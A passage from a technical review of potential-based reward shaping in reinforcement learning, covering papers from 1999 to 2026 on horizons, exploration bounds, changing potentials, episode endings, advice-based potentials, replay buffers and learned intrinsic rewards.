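The exponential growth in H comes from trying whole plans one by one. Laud notes that in a grid with four possible moves, only 2H² + 2H + 1 squares lie within H steps, so an agent that kept track of squares instead of plans could learn in polynomial time. Similarly, the agent that remembered its failed presses opened the lock in about 125 presses without shaping. Shortening the horizon therefore helps most when the learner explores poorly on its own.

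A short horizon also doesn't help if the agent learns the wrong task. A designer could attach a huge reward to any action, and the agent would learn the resulting task almost immediately. Laud therefore requires that the plans that look best over H steps under R + F also be close to best under R. Shaping with V\* as the potential satisfies this requirement with a horizon of one, because the immediate rewards then identify the best action.

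### An estimate that prunes the search

Laud's result applies to an algorithm with very basic exploration. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) asked whether prior knowledge also helps an agent that explores well. Even the best general exploration method may have to visit every state, because the reward could be anywhere. With a rough estimate of each state's value, the agent might be able to rule out large parts of the task in advance.

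They started from UCBVI, an algorithm that adds a novelty bonus to the known task reward. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state and uses these counts to estimate where each action leads. It then computes the best policy for the task reward plus a bonus that shrinks roughly as 1/√n after n tries, follows this policy for one attempt, and updates its counts. Their version, UCBVI-Shaped, makes two changes with the help of a value estimate Ṽ:

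- It scales each bonus by the estimated value of the states that the action leads to, so the agent explores less where little is at stake.
- It never lets the computed value of a state exceed βṼ(s), where β is a number of at least 1.

The main assumption is that V\*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) in every state, so the estimate Ṽ can be too low by at most a factor of β. This ensures that the cap is never below a state's optimal value. If the cap makes an action's best possible return lower than what the agent can achieve by another route, the agent soon stops taking that action and stops visiting the states it could reach only through such actions.

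The result is a bound on *regret*, the total return that the agent loses during learning compared with an optimal policy. Without logarithmic factors, the leading term after T attempts of L steps each is

L × βṼₘₐₓ × √(S′ × A × T)

where Ṽₘₐₓ is the largest estimated value, A is the number of actions, and S′ is the number of states that the estimate has failed to rule out. A second term covers the cost of ruling out the others, and it grows only with the logarithm of T. The corresponding bound for the original algorithm has L² in place of L × βṼₘₐₓ and the full number of states in place of S′.

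If the estimate rules out half the states, the agent needs half as many attempts to reach the same average regret, based on the leading term. The other factor can matter more. In a 20-step task with a single reward of 1, an estimate with βṼₘₐₓ = 1.5 replaces 20 × 20 = 400 with 20 × 1.5 = 30. These are changes in a worst-case guarantee, so actual savings may be smaller.

In simulated mazes, Gupta and colleagues made Ṽ by randomly distorting the true values. The version with both changes learned fastest, usually followed by the version with only the cap. The gains were largest in a double corridor, where the agent starts in the middle, the goal is on the left and everything on the right is irrelevant. They were much smaller in a single corridor, where there is little to rule out. Poor estimates had little effect on learning in an open grid until they became very poor, but they slowed it badly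 in corridors because, as in the lock with the low potential at position 7, a bad estimate is hard to avoid when only a few paths lead to the goal.

UCBVI-Shaped uses its estimate to adjust bonuses and to cap values, which is closer to guiding the agent than to shaping in the strict sense. The theorem does not apply when a designer adds F to R and runs a standard algorithm. It is good evidence that the information in a shaping term can help, but only if the algorithm uses that information.

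### Planning over a shorter horizon

A year earlier, Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, had made a similar point about ordinary potential-based shaping. Even with V\* as the potential, a standard algorithm does not take advantage of the informative immediate rewards, because it still tries to work out the long-term consequences of each action. Their method, HuRL, therefore changes the discount factor as well as the reward. Given a guess h(s) of the optimal value, the agent learns with

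reward r + (1 − λ)γh(s′) and discount factor λγ

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, this is the original task. With λ = 0, the agent looks one step ahead and relies on h for everything after that. If γ is 0.99, rewards matter over roughly 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 steps. Setting λ to 0.95 lowers the discount factor to 0.9405 and shortens this to about 17 steps. The designer raises λ towards 1 during training, so that the agent relies on h early on and on its own experience later.

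Cheng and colleagues proved that the agent's loss compared with the optimal policy is the sum of the regret from not solving the easier problem perfectly and the bias from solving it instead of the original one. A smaller λ makes the regret easier to reduce with limited experience but can increase the bias. If h equals V\*, the bias is zero for every λ. If h is off by at most ε, the bias is at most ε(1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)², which is about 35ε for γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95. So the method can tolerate some error in h, but the guarantee weakens quickly as that error grows.

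The best guess for this purpose is pessimistic, even though Wiewiora's analysis favours optimistic starting estimates. The agent corrects an optimistic starting estimate after it tries the action and gets a lower return than estimated. In HuRL, the guess h stays in the reward while λ is below 1, so an overestimate keeps drawing the agent back to the same place. A guess from a poor policy can also help if it ranks the states correctly. In a ten-state example, the values of a random policy made a better h than those of a short-sighted policy, even though the random policy had the lower return from the start.

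The experiments used simulated robots and soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that trains neural networks. In a reaching task with a sparse reward, SAC did poorly both with and without potential-based shaping, while HuRL reached the best performance much faster. HuRL also learned faster in four tasks with dense rewards, although the gain was minor in one of them and in another it may have settled on a worse solution. Overall, SAC did worse with the potential-based reward than with the original one. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the potential changed the scale of the rewards, to which SAC is sensitive, and that the algorithm did not shorten its horizon to use the new information. In a test on one of the robots, performance dropped when they raised λ above 0.98, which supports the second explanation.

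### A running humanoid

Most early successes with potentials came from grid worlds and other small problems. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) tested them on a simulated humanoid robot that had to run at a commanded speed and turning rate. A neural network controlled ten leg joints and was trained with PPO, which improves a policy in limited steps. The baseline reward covered speed, turning, smooth movement and safe joint limits. A second version added direct rewards for an upright body, a height of 0.6 metres and symmetrical legs. A third used the same three quantities as potentials, so the robot earned rewards for improving them but not for keeping them high.

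In ten runs of each version, the robot learned slightly faster with the potentials and reached a slightly higher final score on the baseline reward. The variance between runs was 0.95, about half that of direct rewards (1.91) or the baseline alone (2.03). The baseline reward already gave the robot feedback at every step, so the reward horizon was probably short to begin with, which would explain the small gain in speed.

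The main advantage of potentials was that the weights needed less tuning. Jeon and colleagues varied each weight from a tenth to ten times its normal value. With large direct rewards, the robot optimised the extra terms at the expense of running, especially the term for an upright body, since a running body naturally sways. With potentials, the results changed much less. The robots also differed at normal weights, where the one with direct rewards ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, close to the target, and the one with potentials ran at 0.639 metres.

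Both kinds of shaping also corrected the baseline policies' tendency to run with the robot's legs turned inwards. This posture probably helped the robot avoid falling early in training, but it later made fast turns difficult. Potentials can thus lead an agent out of a bad habit without permanently rewarding the alternative. However, the experiment was not a pure test of the 1999 theorem, because the team found training unstable with the correct discount factor in the shaping term and replaced it with 1, which technically gives up the theorem's guarantee.

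### Adding a constant to the potential

The size of a potential can matter even when its differences do not change. If a designer adds a constant c to the potential of every state except the final ones, each ordinary step earns (1 − γ)c less. The theorem still holds, so the optimal policies stay the same. In the analysis by Cheng and colleagues, adding a constant to h changes neither the regret nor the bias of a given policy. But an agent's policy changes during training, and the constant affects which actions look good after the first try.

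Müller and Kudenko derived the condition for this. Suppose all estimates start at Q₀. The first update of an action moves its estimate towards R + F + γQ₀, so the estimate rises only if

R + F > (1 − γ)Q₀

The agent then tends to repeat the action, and otherwise tends to avoid it. For the potential to guide early exploration, the agent should tend to repeat steps towards the goal and avoid other steps. If every step also has a task reward of −1, the agent may tend to avoid even steps towards the goal. Adding a suitable constant to the potential cancels the task reward and the starting estimate, so that only the direction of the step matters.

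One experiment used a grid world with a reward only at the goal and combined three starting estimates (−1, 0 and 1) with different constants added to the potential. For each starting estimate, only the constant from the paper's formula led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. With a reward of −1 per step, the formula's constant made some runs converge very quickly, while others failed. With γ = 0.95 and estimates starting at zero, the formula lowers the potential by 20. Final states must keep a potential of zero, so any step that ends an attempt earns an extra 20, even when the attempt ends because of the time limit. Some agents therefore kept returning to a place where an earlier attempt had timed out.

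The effect also appeared in deep learning. DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, learned to balance a pole on a cart for a reward of 1 per step. Every constant that lowered the reward per step or left it unchanged made learning faster and more reliable than no shaping. Constants that raised it left performance close to zero. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, with a penalty of 1 per step. The agent solved this task reliably only with no constant or with the constant that cancelled the penalty, and the latter worked better.

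Discounting creates a further problem that no constant fully removes. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 9, a step that raises the potential by less than about 0.09 has a negative shaping reward, because discounting the new potential subtracts more than the step added. An agent that makes slow but steady progress can therefore be penalized at every step. With negative potentials, small steps backwards earn a positive shaping reward instead.

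### Controlled comparisons in 2026

The clearest recent test of what makes a potential helpful comes from Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*. They fixed the conditions, measures and statistical tests in advance and changed only the reward between conditions. A PPO agent that could see only a small area around itself had to cross a 9 by 9 grid through a single opening in a wall or in a line of deadly lava. One potential was based on the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other on the length of the shortest open path. They ran each condition ten times, for 160 runs in total.

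In the lava task, the agent learned faster with the path potential than with the straight-line potential or with no shaping. The straight-line potential did not detectably improve on no shaping. It often rises toward the barrier instead of the opening, so it is too low along part of the correct route. A third shaping term, like the bicycle's reward, rewarded progress along the potential without penalizing retreat, and none of the 20 agents trained with it learned the task. The path potential did better with both sizes of view, although with ten runs per condition, one of the comparisons only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.0499).

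The straight-line potential also more than doubled deaths in lava early in training. Halfway to the goal, the potential is about −0.5, and death resets it to zero. A step into the lava therefore gives an immediate shaping reward of about 0.5, compared with 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Dying is never optimal, because the shaping rewards add up to the same total over a whole attempt either way, but an agent that has rarely reached the goal has little experience of what it loses by dying.

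*RECREG* (2026), a study of methods that keep agents within safety rules, also found that a potential can impair learning. A potential derived automatically from the rules made learning slightly less stable and led to a suboptimal policy, whereas a second, cycle-based form of shaping improved stability and reached the optimum.

Even the path potential sometimes failed. In the task with an ordinary wall and the smaller view, some of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agents moved in loops and never learned to reach the goal. One possible cause was the discount factor, which gives an agent a small reward for standing still when the potential is negative. The researchers added a constant to the potential that turned this reward into a small penalty, but the loops remained, and their cause is still unknown.

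## Potentials that change during training, episode endings and unreliable advice (from 2003)

### Where an attempt ends

The 1999 theorem relies on the total shaping reward along a route, which is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T steps. The first term vanishes only if the task never ends. If the task ends after a few steps, this term remains, and its size depends on where the agent finished.

Suppose an agent stands between two exits, with γ = 0.9 and a potential of 0 at the start. The left exit has a task reward of 1 and a potential of 0. The right exit has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 5. With shaping, the left exit gives a total reward of 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, and the right exit gives 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The agent therefore learns to take the right exit, even though it has no task reward. Any potential above 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 on the right exit has the same effect.

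In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) traced such failures to the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T). In Grześ's own example, one exit has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. Shaping makes the agent prefer the second exit whenever the discount factor is above 10/99, or about 0.1. The fix is to set the potential to 0 in every state where an attempt ends. Both exits in the small example then have a shaping reward of 0, and the agent goes left.

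Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the last step, but that only moves the problem back by one step. Suppose a short passage leads to each exit, with a potential of 0 in the left passage and 5 in the right. The agent receives 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for entering the right-hand passage, and no later step cancels it. If the exit instead has a potential of 0 and the last step is shaped too, that step has a shaping reward of 0 − 5 = −5, which discounting reduces to −4.5, cancelling the earlier 4.5.

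Without discounting, all the exits can share the same non-zero potential, because the agent receives it exactly once whichever route it takes. With discounting, the agent receives more of it by exiting earlier. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and both exits have a potential of 5. The exit with no reward is one step away, and the exit with a reward of 1 is five steps away. The agent earns 4.5 by taking the near exit and 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵ × 5 ≈ 3.61 by taking the far one, so it again makes the wrong choice.

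The condition also applies to attempts that a time limit cuts short. The state in which time runs out needs a potential of 0 for that attempt, although it can keep its usual potential in others. Setting the potential to 0 can mislead an agent during learning. It led some of Müller and Kudenko's agents to keep returning to places where they had timed out. The agents could not see how much time was left, so they presumably linked the extra reward at the time limit to the place.

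The leftover term is useful for one family of algorithms. R-max builds a model of the task and assumes that anything it has not tried often enough leads to the highest possible value. Its plans stop at the first unknown state, so unknown states act as episode endings during planning. Grześ shows that if they all have a potential of 0, shaping has no effect on where R-max explores, however informative the potential is elsewhere. If unknown states closer to the goal have higher potentials, the agent tries those first. R-max keeps its exploration guarantee as long as the potentials of unknown states are not negative and true final states have a potential of 0. An earlier analysis had required potentials at least as high as the optimal values, but Grześ found that this requirement came from a term added by mistake.

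### A potential that changes while the agent learns

The original theorem also assumes a fixed potential, but a designer's best estimate may improve during training. Laud's 2004 thesis held that the potential must converge before the agent can. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) proved that the potential does not have to converge, provided that the shaping term uses each state's potential at the time the agent arrives there.

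Write Φₖ(s) for the potential of state s at step k. For the sum to cancel, the number that the agent gains on arriving in a state must match the number that it loses on leaving. An agent that leaves s at step k arrives in s′ at step k + 1, so the shaping term has to be

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

Over three steps, the discounted sum is

[γΦ₁(s₁) − Φ₀(s₀)] + γ[γΦ₂(s₂) − Φ₁(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ₃(s₃) − Φ₂(s₂)] = γ³Φ₃(s₃) − Φ₀(s₀)

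As before, the middle terms cancel. The last term disappears, as it does for a fixed potential, if the task continues forever with bounded potentials or if the final state has a potential of 0. Under these conditions, the potentials can change in any way during training.

Fading shows how easily a program can break this rule. Designers often want a shaping term to disappear by the end of training, so they multiply it by a weight wₖ that falls from 1 to 0. The obvious formula is wₖ[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)]. But the potential at step k is now wₖΦ, so the correct formula, which Bahrpeyma also gives, is

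F = γwₖ₊₁Φ(s′) − wₖΦ(s)

The obvious formula exceeds the correct one by γ(wₖ − wₖ₊₁)Φ(s′) at every step, so while the weight is falling, the agent earns extra reward for being in states with a high potential. For example, with γ = 0.99 and a weight that falls by 0.001 per step, an agent that waits in a state with a potential of 5 earns about 0.005 too much per step, or a discounted total of about 0.5. If the weight drops from 1 to 0 in a single step, the agent earns 4.95 too much. A slow fade therefore does less damage than a sudden drop, but it can still change the agent's choice between actions of similar value. The problem disappears if the weight changes only between attempts and final states have a potential of 0, since the potential is then fixed within each attempt.

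Devlin and Kudenko tested their result with potentials that never settled. An agent had to cross a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps, with a reward of −1 per step and 100 at the goal. Every time the agent entered a square, the program gave that square a new random potential between 0 and 50. In another version, the random number lay between 0 and the square's distance from the goal, which on average rewarded moving away. Over 100 runs of 1,000 attempts each, the agents learned the 41-step route with both kinds of shaping and without any. Both kinds slowed learning, but the potential between 0 and 50 was worse, because the other rewarded moving away from the goal, which is sometimes correct in a maze. The test refutes the view that the potential must settle before the agent's learning can, but it is weak evidence about neural networks because the agents stored their values in a table.

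A changing potential is also not equivalent to a set of starting estimates. Wiewiora's result covers a potential known before training, and starting estimates cannot include later changes. A changing potential can therefore keep influencing exploration throughout training.

When several agents learn at once, the guarantee is weaker. Shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies where no agent can gain by changing only its own policy, but it can affect which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a game where the first agent chooses between a safe route with a reward of 5 and a risky one with a reward of 10 if the two agents then pick the same action and −10 if they do not. Without shaping, the agents learned to coordinate on the 10 less than a tenth of the time. With random potentials, they did so more often and never settled on the −10.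 If the potential at the end of an episode is not zero, the equilibria themselves can change. Grześ showed, in a slightly different version of the game, that a large potential on the losing state turns losing into an equilibrium.

### What the potential may depend on

The pairing rule works whatever makes the potential change. What the guarantee covers, however, depends on the cause. Bahrpeyma sorts the cases by how much information one would have to add to the state before the shaping reward became an ordinary function of states and actions:

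| The potential changes with | Information to add to the state | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| A schedule fixed in advance | The time | The original task plus a clock |
| Visit counts, or a belief that the agent updates step by step | Those counts or that belief | The original task, if they contain everything that affects the potential |
| The agent's value estimates, stored experience or current policy | The internal state of the learning agent | The agent and the task as one combined system |
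| The whole history, with no shorter summary | The whole history | Histories instead of states |

In the third row, the claim is no longer about the original task. In an ordinary task, the same action in the same state always has the same expected reward. If the potential depends on the agent's own estimates, the reward for a step also depends on what the agent has learned so far, so R + F no longer defines a fixed problem on the original states. The shaping rewards along any single route still cancel, but a statement about optimal policies now refers to a system whose state includes every weight of the agent's neural network. Bahrpeyma concludes that this does not show that the original task's optimal policies are preserved, and that researchers should not claim they are.

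A potential can also seem to change when it doesn't. In the 1999 flag task, the potential rose with each flag, but the flags were part of the state and the formula did not change. Bahrpeyma likewise treats the current step of a plan as part of the state, so the original theorem covers potentials that depend on it.

### Turning advice into a potential

An estimate of the distance to a goal is already a number for each state, so it makes a natural potential. Much human advice is about actions instead, such as "push the cart towards the side on which the pole is leaning". In 2003 Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended potentials to pairs of a state and an action. The shaping term is then γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the agent's next action, and the shaped values become

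Q′(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s, a)

When the potential depends on the action, shaping subtracts different amounts from the values of actions in the same state. Suppose the true values of two actions are 1 and 0.9 and their potentials are 0.5 and 0. The shaped values are 0.5 and 0.9, so the worse action looks better. The agent therefore has to add Φ(s, a) back to each shaped value before it compares actions.

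Potentials of this kind are still awkward to specify. Suppose an expert wants to encourage the same action in two states and gives it a potential of 1 in both. If the action takes the agent from one state to the other and the agent repeats it there, the shaping reward without discounting is 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent gets no encouragement. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) proposed a way for the expert to specify the reward directly and have the program find the potential.

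Let E(s, a) be the expert's reward. While the agent learns its main values, it also learns a second table Φ from the reward −E. Once this table has settled, it satisfies on average

Φ(s, a) = −E(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

Rearranging this gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = E(s, a). The left side is the shaping term, so the agent receives the expert's advice as a potential. Harutyunyan and colleagues then added up the shaping rewards from the beginning of training and obtained −Φ₀(s, a), where Φ₀ is the table's starting value. They argued that if the table starts at zero, there is nothing to add back and the agent can choose the action with the highest shaped value.

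Their first test was a 20 by 20 grid with a goal in the bottom right corner and advice that rewarded every step to the right or down. An agent given this advice as a plain extra reward got worse over time because it found a loop, much like the bicycle agent. The agent with the learned potential reached the goal and learned faster than one without advice. In a pole-balancing task, the method also beat four alternatives, including the plain extra reward.

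### The flaw in the proof

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found that the method does not preserve the optimal policy. The sum −Φ₀(s, a) is correct only for the first action of training. At step 500, an agent compares actions by the rewards from that step onwards, and the shaping rewards among them add up to −Φ₅₀₀(s, a). By then the table is no longer zero, and its values differ between actions. To recover the best policy, the agent has to add back the current table, not the initial one.

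The 2015 equations also lead to this conclusion. Once the table has settled, the shaping reward equals the expert's reward on average. An agent that simply follows the shaped values then maximises R + E, as if the designer had added the advice to the task reward. The earlier experiments did not reveal this because they used only good advice. In the grid, the table may also not have settled within the 100 attempts of each run, which would explain why the agent did not find the loop.

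Behboudian and colleagues demonstrated the failure in a grid of four squares, with a reward of 1 at the goal, γ = 0.3 and an expert who rewarded steps away from the goal. An agent next to the goal gets 1 by finishing, but if each step away earns 1 in advice, it gets 1/(1 − 0.3²) ≈ 1.10 by stepping away and coming back forever. The 2015 method did not reach the optimal policy in this grid, even when the agent began with far more random exploration, but the corrected version, which adds back the current table, did reach it.

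However, the corrected version lost the benefit of the advice. It learned more slowly than an agent with no advice when the expert rewarded steps towards the goal. With positive advice, the table becomes more and more negative during learning. When choosing an action, the agent therefore subtracts more from the advised actions than the earlier shaping rewards added to them.

The remedy, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns its main values Q from the task reward only and keeps the table Φ separately. When it acts, it chooses the action with the largest

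Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

Φ accumulates the advice with a minus sign, so subtracting Φ favours the advised actions. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each attempt until it reaches 0. From then on the agent is an ordinary learner with the original reward, and the advice has affected only the experience the agent collected. PIES is therefore a form of guidance, not a shaping term, and Bahrpeyma classifies it the same way.

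PIES reached the optimal policy in the small grid with both good and bad advice. Good advice helped only slightly there, because the task takes few attempts to learn anyway, but it helped more in the 20 by 20 grid and in pole balancing. The comparison somewhat favors PIES, because Behboudian and colleagues picked the best fading speed for each kind of advice. In the small grid, C was 5 for the bad expert and 50 for the good one. A user who doesn't know how good the advice is has to guess the speed. A bad guess slows training but should not affect the final policy, provided the agent still explores after the advice has faded.

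### Feedback from a trainer

There is also a case for keeping advice out of the reward when it comes from a person who watches the agent and presses a button. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, argued that such feedback differs from a task reward in several ways:

- It arrives late. People need at least about 0.3 seconds to react, so in a fast task the feedback refers to earlier actions, and the current state and action do not determine it.
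- It changes over time. A good trainer rewards improvement and raises the standard as the agent gets better, as Skinner's trainer did with the pigeon. A fixed reward function cannot describe this.
- It already takes the future into account. A trainer who knows draughts may punish a move that loses the game much later, even if it costs no piece now.

The last difference matters most for shaping. A learning agent normally has to work out an action's long-term consequences from later rewards, whereas a trainer's feedback judges the action directly. If the designer adds this feedback to the task reward, the agent can't tell them apart and treats the trainer's judgments as more reward to accumulate. The designer also has to decide how much a press of the button is worth relative to the task reward, which takes tuning for each task and probably for each trainer.

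Knox and Stone's system TAMER instead learns to predict the trainer's feedback and takes the action with the highest predicted immediate feedback. It does not add up feedback over time, so it has no incentive to repeat a loop of actions to collect more. In Tetris, agents trained this way cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game, when other learning methods had cleared five at most. Some of those methods later cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. TAMER does not use the task reward, so the trainer's knowledge limits how good the agent can become. Knox and colleagues call their principles conjectures, and the Tetris experiment did not compare separate signals with combined ones.

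### The agent's own estimates as a potential

If no expert is available, the agent can supply the potential. The ideal potential is V\*, which a learning agent is already estimating. In 2010 Grześ and Kudenko used values learned on a coarser version of the task. According to Bahrpeyma, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025) use the agent's current value estimate V as the potential.

The total reward for a step is then r + γV(s′) − V(s), which measures how much better the step turned out than the agent had estimated. This gives immediate feedback without prior knowledge, but if all the estimates start at zero, the shaping term stays zero until the agent finds its first task reward. On the 20-step lock, such a potential could spread information about the first success but would not make it happen sooner.

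A potential learned only from the shaped reward also depends on itself, because the agent estimates V\* − Φ instead of V\*. If the agent uses this estimate, V, as its potential, the two are consistent only where V = V\* − V, so V is half of V\*. This potential is still usable because it ranks the states in the same order as V\*, and Ng and colleagues also tested a potential at half strength.

The program has to set a learned potential to zero in final states, since learning doesn't ensure this. Because the potential also depends on the agent's own estimates, the guarantee in the third row of the table above applies. The convergence results that Bahrpeyma reviews for such methods cover agents that store values in tables, not the neural networks with which designers would most like to use these methods.

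### Rewards from stored experience

Many deep-learning agents store each step and its reward in a *replay buffer* so that they can learn from the same step many times. If the potential changes after a step is stored, the designer has to decide how to handle the stored shaping reward.

Suppose an agent goes from a start with potential 0 through a middle state to an exit with potential 0, with γ = 0.9 and no task reward. The middle state had a potential of 2 when the agent passed through it, and has since risen to 5. The table shows the shaping rewards for both steps:

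| Stored shaping rewards | Into the middle state | Out of the middle state | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left as recorded | 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 |
| Only the arrival term recomputed | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 2.7 |
| Both terms recomputed | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 0 − 5 = −5 | 0 |

Recomputing only the arrival term breaks the pairing rule. The agent then gains 2.7 for a route worth nothing, and would prefer it to an exit with a task reward of 1. Bahrpeyma notes that no version of the theorem applies to a route scored this way.

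Leaving the rewards as recorded can distort Q-learning's estimates, even though it looks safe in the table. Q-learning combines the reward for one step with its current estimate for the next state, which may come from other visits, rather than adding up the whole route. If the agent has learned the value of the middle state from later visits, when the potential was already 5, that value is −5. The old first step then appears to be worth 1.8 + 0.9 × (−5) = −2.7, so the outdated reward makes a harmless route look bad.

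The consistent option is to store only the task reward and compute both shaping terms from the current potential whenever the agent samples a step. The shaping term then has the fixed form of the 1999 theorem, but the correct shaped values change whenever the potential does. If the potential of a state rises by 3, the value of every action there falls by 3, and the agent has to learn the new values even though the best action is the same. Bahrpeyma describes this as a sequence of different problems that share their optimal policies. No theorem in the review shows that a neural network can keep up with the changes. Published descriptions also don't always specify which terms a program recomputes, so Bahrpeyma leaves open whether the claimed guarantee holds for a 2026 method whose potential comes from a vision-language model.

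## Adjusting the shaping term by its measured results (from 2009)

### Rewards that suit a limited agent

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy, but a practical agent rarely finds one. A designer could instead judge a shaping term of any form only by how well the trained agent does under R. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) formalized this idea in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* They fix a learning agent, a set of candidate reward functions and a range of environments. The agent spends a whole lifetime with each candidate, and its behaviour is scored by a separate measure called fitness, which corresponds to the task reward here. The *optimal reward* is the candidate with the highest average fitness, and finding it is the *optimal reward problem*.

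In Singh and colleagues' first test, a Q-learning agent lived for 75,000 steps in a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by 1 for each step it was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The most direct translation of fitness, a positive reward when the agent was not hungry and zero otherwise, did very poorly. The best reward function gave a hungry agent −0.01 per step, or −0.05 if it was also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best one that ignored thirst included a penalty for being thirsty, but only a narrow range of penalties helped. Some other reward functions made relief from thirst so rewarding that the agent ate too rarely.

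A perfect learner would not need the penalty, because it would work out that drinking makes eating possible. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argued that a different reward helps because real agents have limits, such as a short planning horizon or no memory. In their experiments, an agent looked for a worm at the end of one of three corridors. Whenever it ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of another corridor. The agent could get one reward for eating and another for actions it had not taken recently in its current position. The second reward does not fade with experience, so the agent keeps searching throughout its life.

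One version of the agent could see the worm but planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. The extra reward made no difference at a depth of zero, where the agent acted at random, or from a depth of eight, where it could always plan a route to the worm. At some depths in between, it helped at least as much as planning two steps further. Another version could see the worm only when standing on it, and did not remember which corridors it had just checked:

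| Agent | Worms eaten per step |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.0000086 |
| Random actions | 0.0060 |
| Best combination of the two rewards | 0.0745 |
| Agent that remembers where it has looked | 0.1153 |

The third agent reached about 65% of the last one's result without any memory of its search. This is the strongest case for judging a shaping term by its results, because potential-based shaping would have preserved an optimal policy that this agent could not carry out. However, Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the benefit disappears for an agent without such limits, so a reward that suits one agent may be useless or harmful to a more capable one.

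### The two-level problem

Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers in a shaping term F_θ, and let w stand for the parameters of the policy, for example the weights of a neural network. The designer then faces one optimisation inside another:

- Inner level: the learning algorithm trains on R + F_θ and arrives at the policy parameters w(θ).
- Outer level: the designer chooses θ to maximise J(w(θ)), the expected return under R alone.

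At the outer level, the shaping term is a setting of the training procedure, like a learning rate. A person can carry out this level by hand, revising the reward after each training run, and a language model can also make these revisions.

Exhaustive search takes a lot of computation even for tiny tasks. Testing each of the 3,240 hunger-and-thirst rewards for one lifetime takes 243 million steps, and averaging out luck requires repeated runs. Bratman, Singh and colleagues, in *Strong Mitigation*, called the existing results "weak mitigation" because they show only that a better reward exists. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, replaced the search with a gradient, which indicates how a small change in each number in the reward would affect the result. Their method worked only for agents that plan with a model of the task, because it differentiates the planner's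 output with respect to the reward. Agents that learn by trial and error need a different derivation.

### A gradient through one policy update

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, found one for *policy-gradient* methods, which change the policy directly to make actions with high returns more likely. In the simplest version, after the agent takes action a in state s, the update is

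w′ = w + α × G × ∇log π(a | s)

Here α is the step size, and ∇log π(a | s) is the direction in which the parameters have to move to make the action more likely. G is the return that followed, and it is the sum of a task part G_R and a shaping part G_F. Only the shaping part depends on θ, so the effect of θ on the new parameters is

dw′/dθ = α × (dG_F/dθ) × ∇log π(a | s)

The chain rule then gives the effect of θ on the task return:

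dJ/dθ = (dJ/dw′) × (dw′/dθ)

The first factor on the right is an ordinary policy gradient, computed with the task reward only. The method alternates between updating the policy with R + F_θ and moving θ a small step in the direction of dJ/dθ.

For example, suppose a task has one decision, in which action A has a task reward of 1 and action B has 0. The policy chooses A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)), which is 0.5 at w = 0. The bonus for A, θ, starts at zero, and α is 1. The average update moves w from 0 to 0.25 × (1 + θ) = 0.25, which raises the probability of A to 0.56. There, dJ/dw′ is about 0.246 and dw′/dθ is 0.25, so dJ/dθ is about 0.06. The outer level therefore increases the bonus, and the next update moves the policy further towards A. If the bonus were for B, dJ/dθ would be about −0.06, and the outer level would turn the bonus into a penalty.

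The first factor strictly requires a new episode with the updated policy. To save data, Zheng and colleagues reuse the old episode and correct for the change in action probabilities.

A neural network served as the shaping term in tests on 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps per game. The agent with the learned reward outscored the same agent without it in all 15 games, by more than ten percent in nine of them. It also beat an agent with a small constant bonus for staying alive in all but two games. In five simulated robot tasks where the task reward arrived only every 20 steps, the learned reward improved results in four and worsened them in the fifth, which used a four-legged robot called Ant. In three of the five tasks, agents trained on the learned reward alone did about as well as those trained on both the learned and task rewards. The learned reward evidently reflected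 much of what the task reward required, which a bonus for staying alive could not do.

### Learning how much weight to give a shaping term

Designers often already have a shaping term and do not know whether to trust it. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, keep the given term f and learn only its weight z, which can differ between states and actions:

reward = R(s, a) + z(s, a) × f(s, a)

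They compute the outer gradient in three ways. The first uses the one-update derivation above. The second also carries forward the effects of earlier updates. The third, which takes the least computation, makes the weight an extra input to the policy, so they can differentiate the policy with respect to the weight directly.

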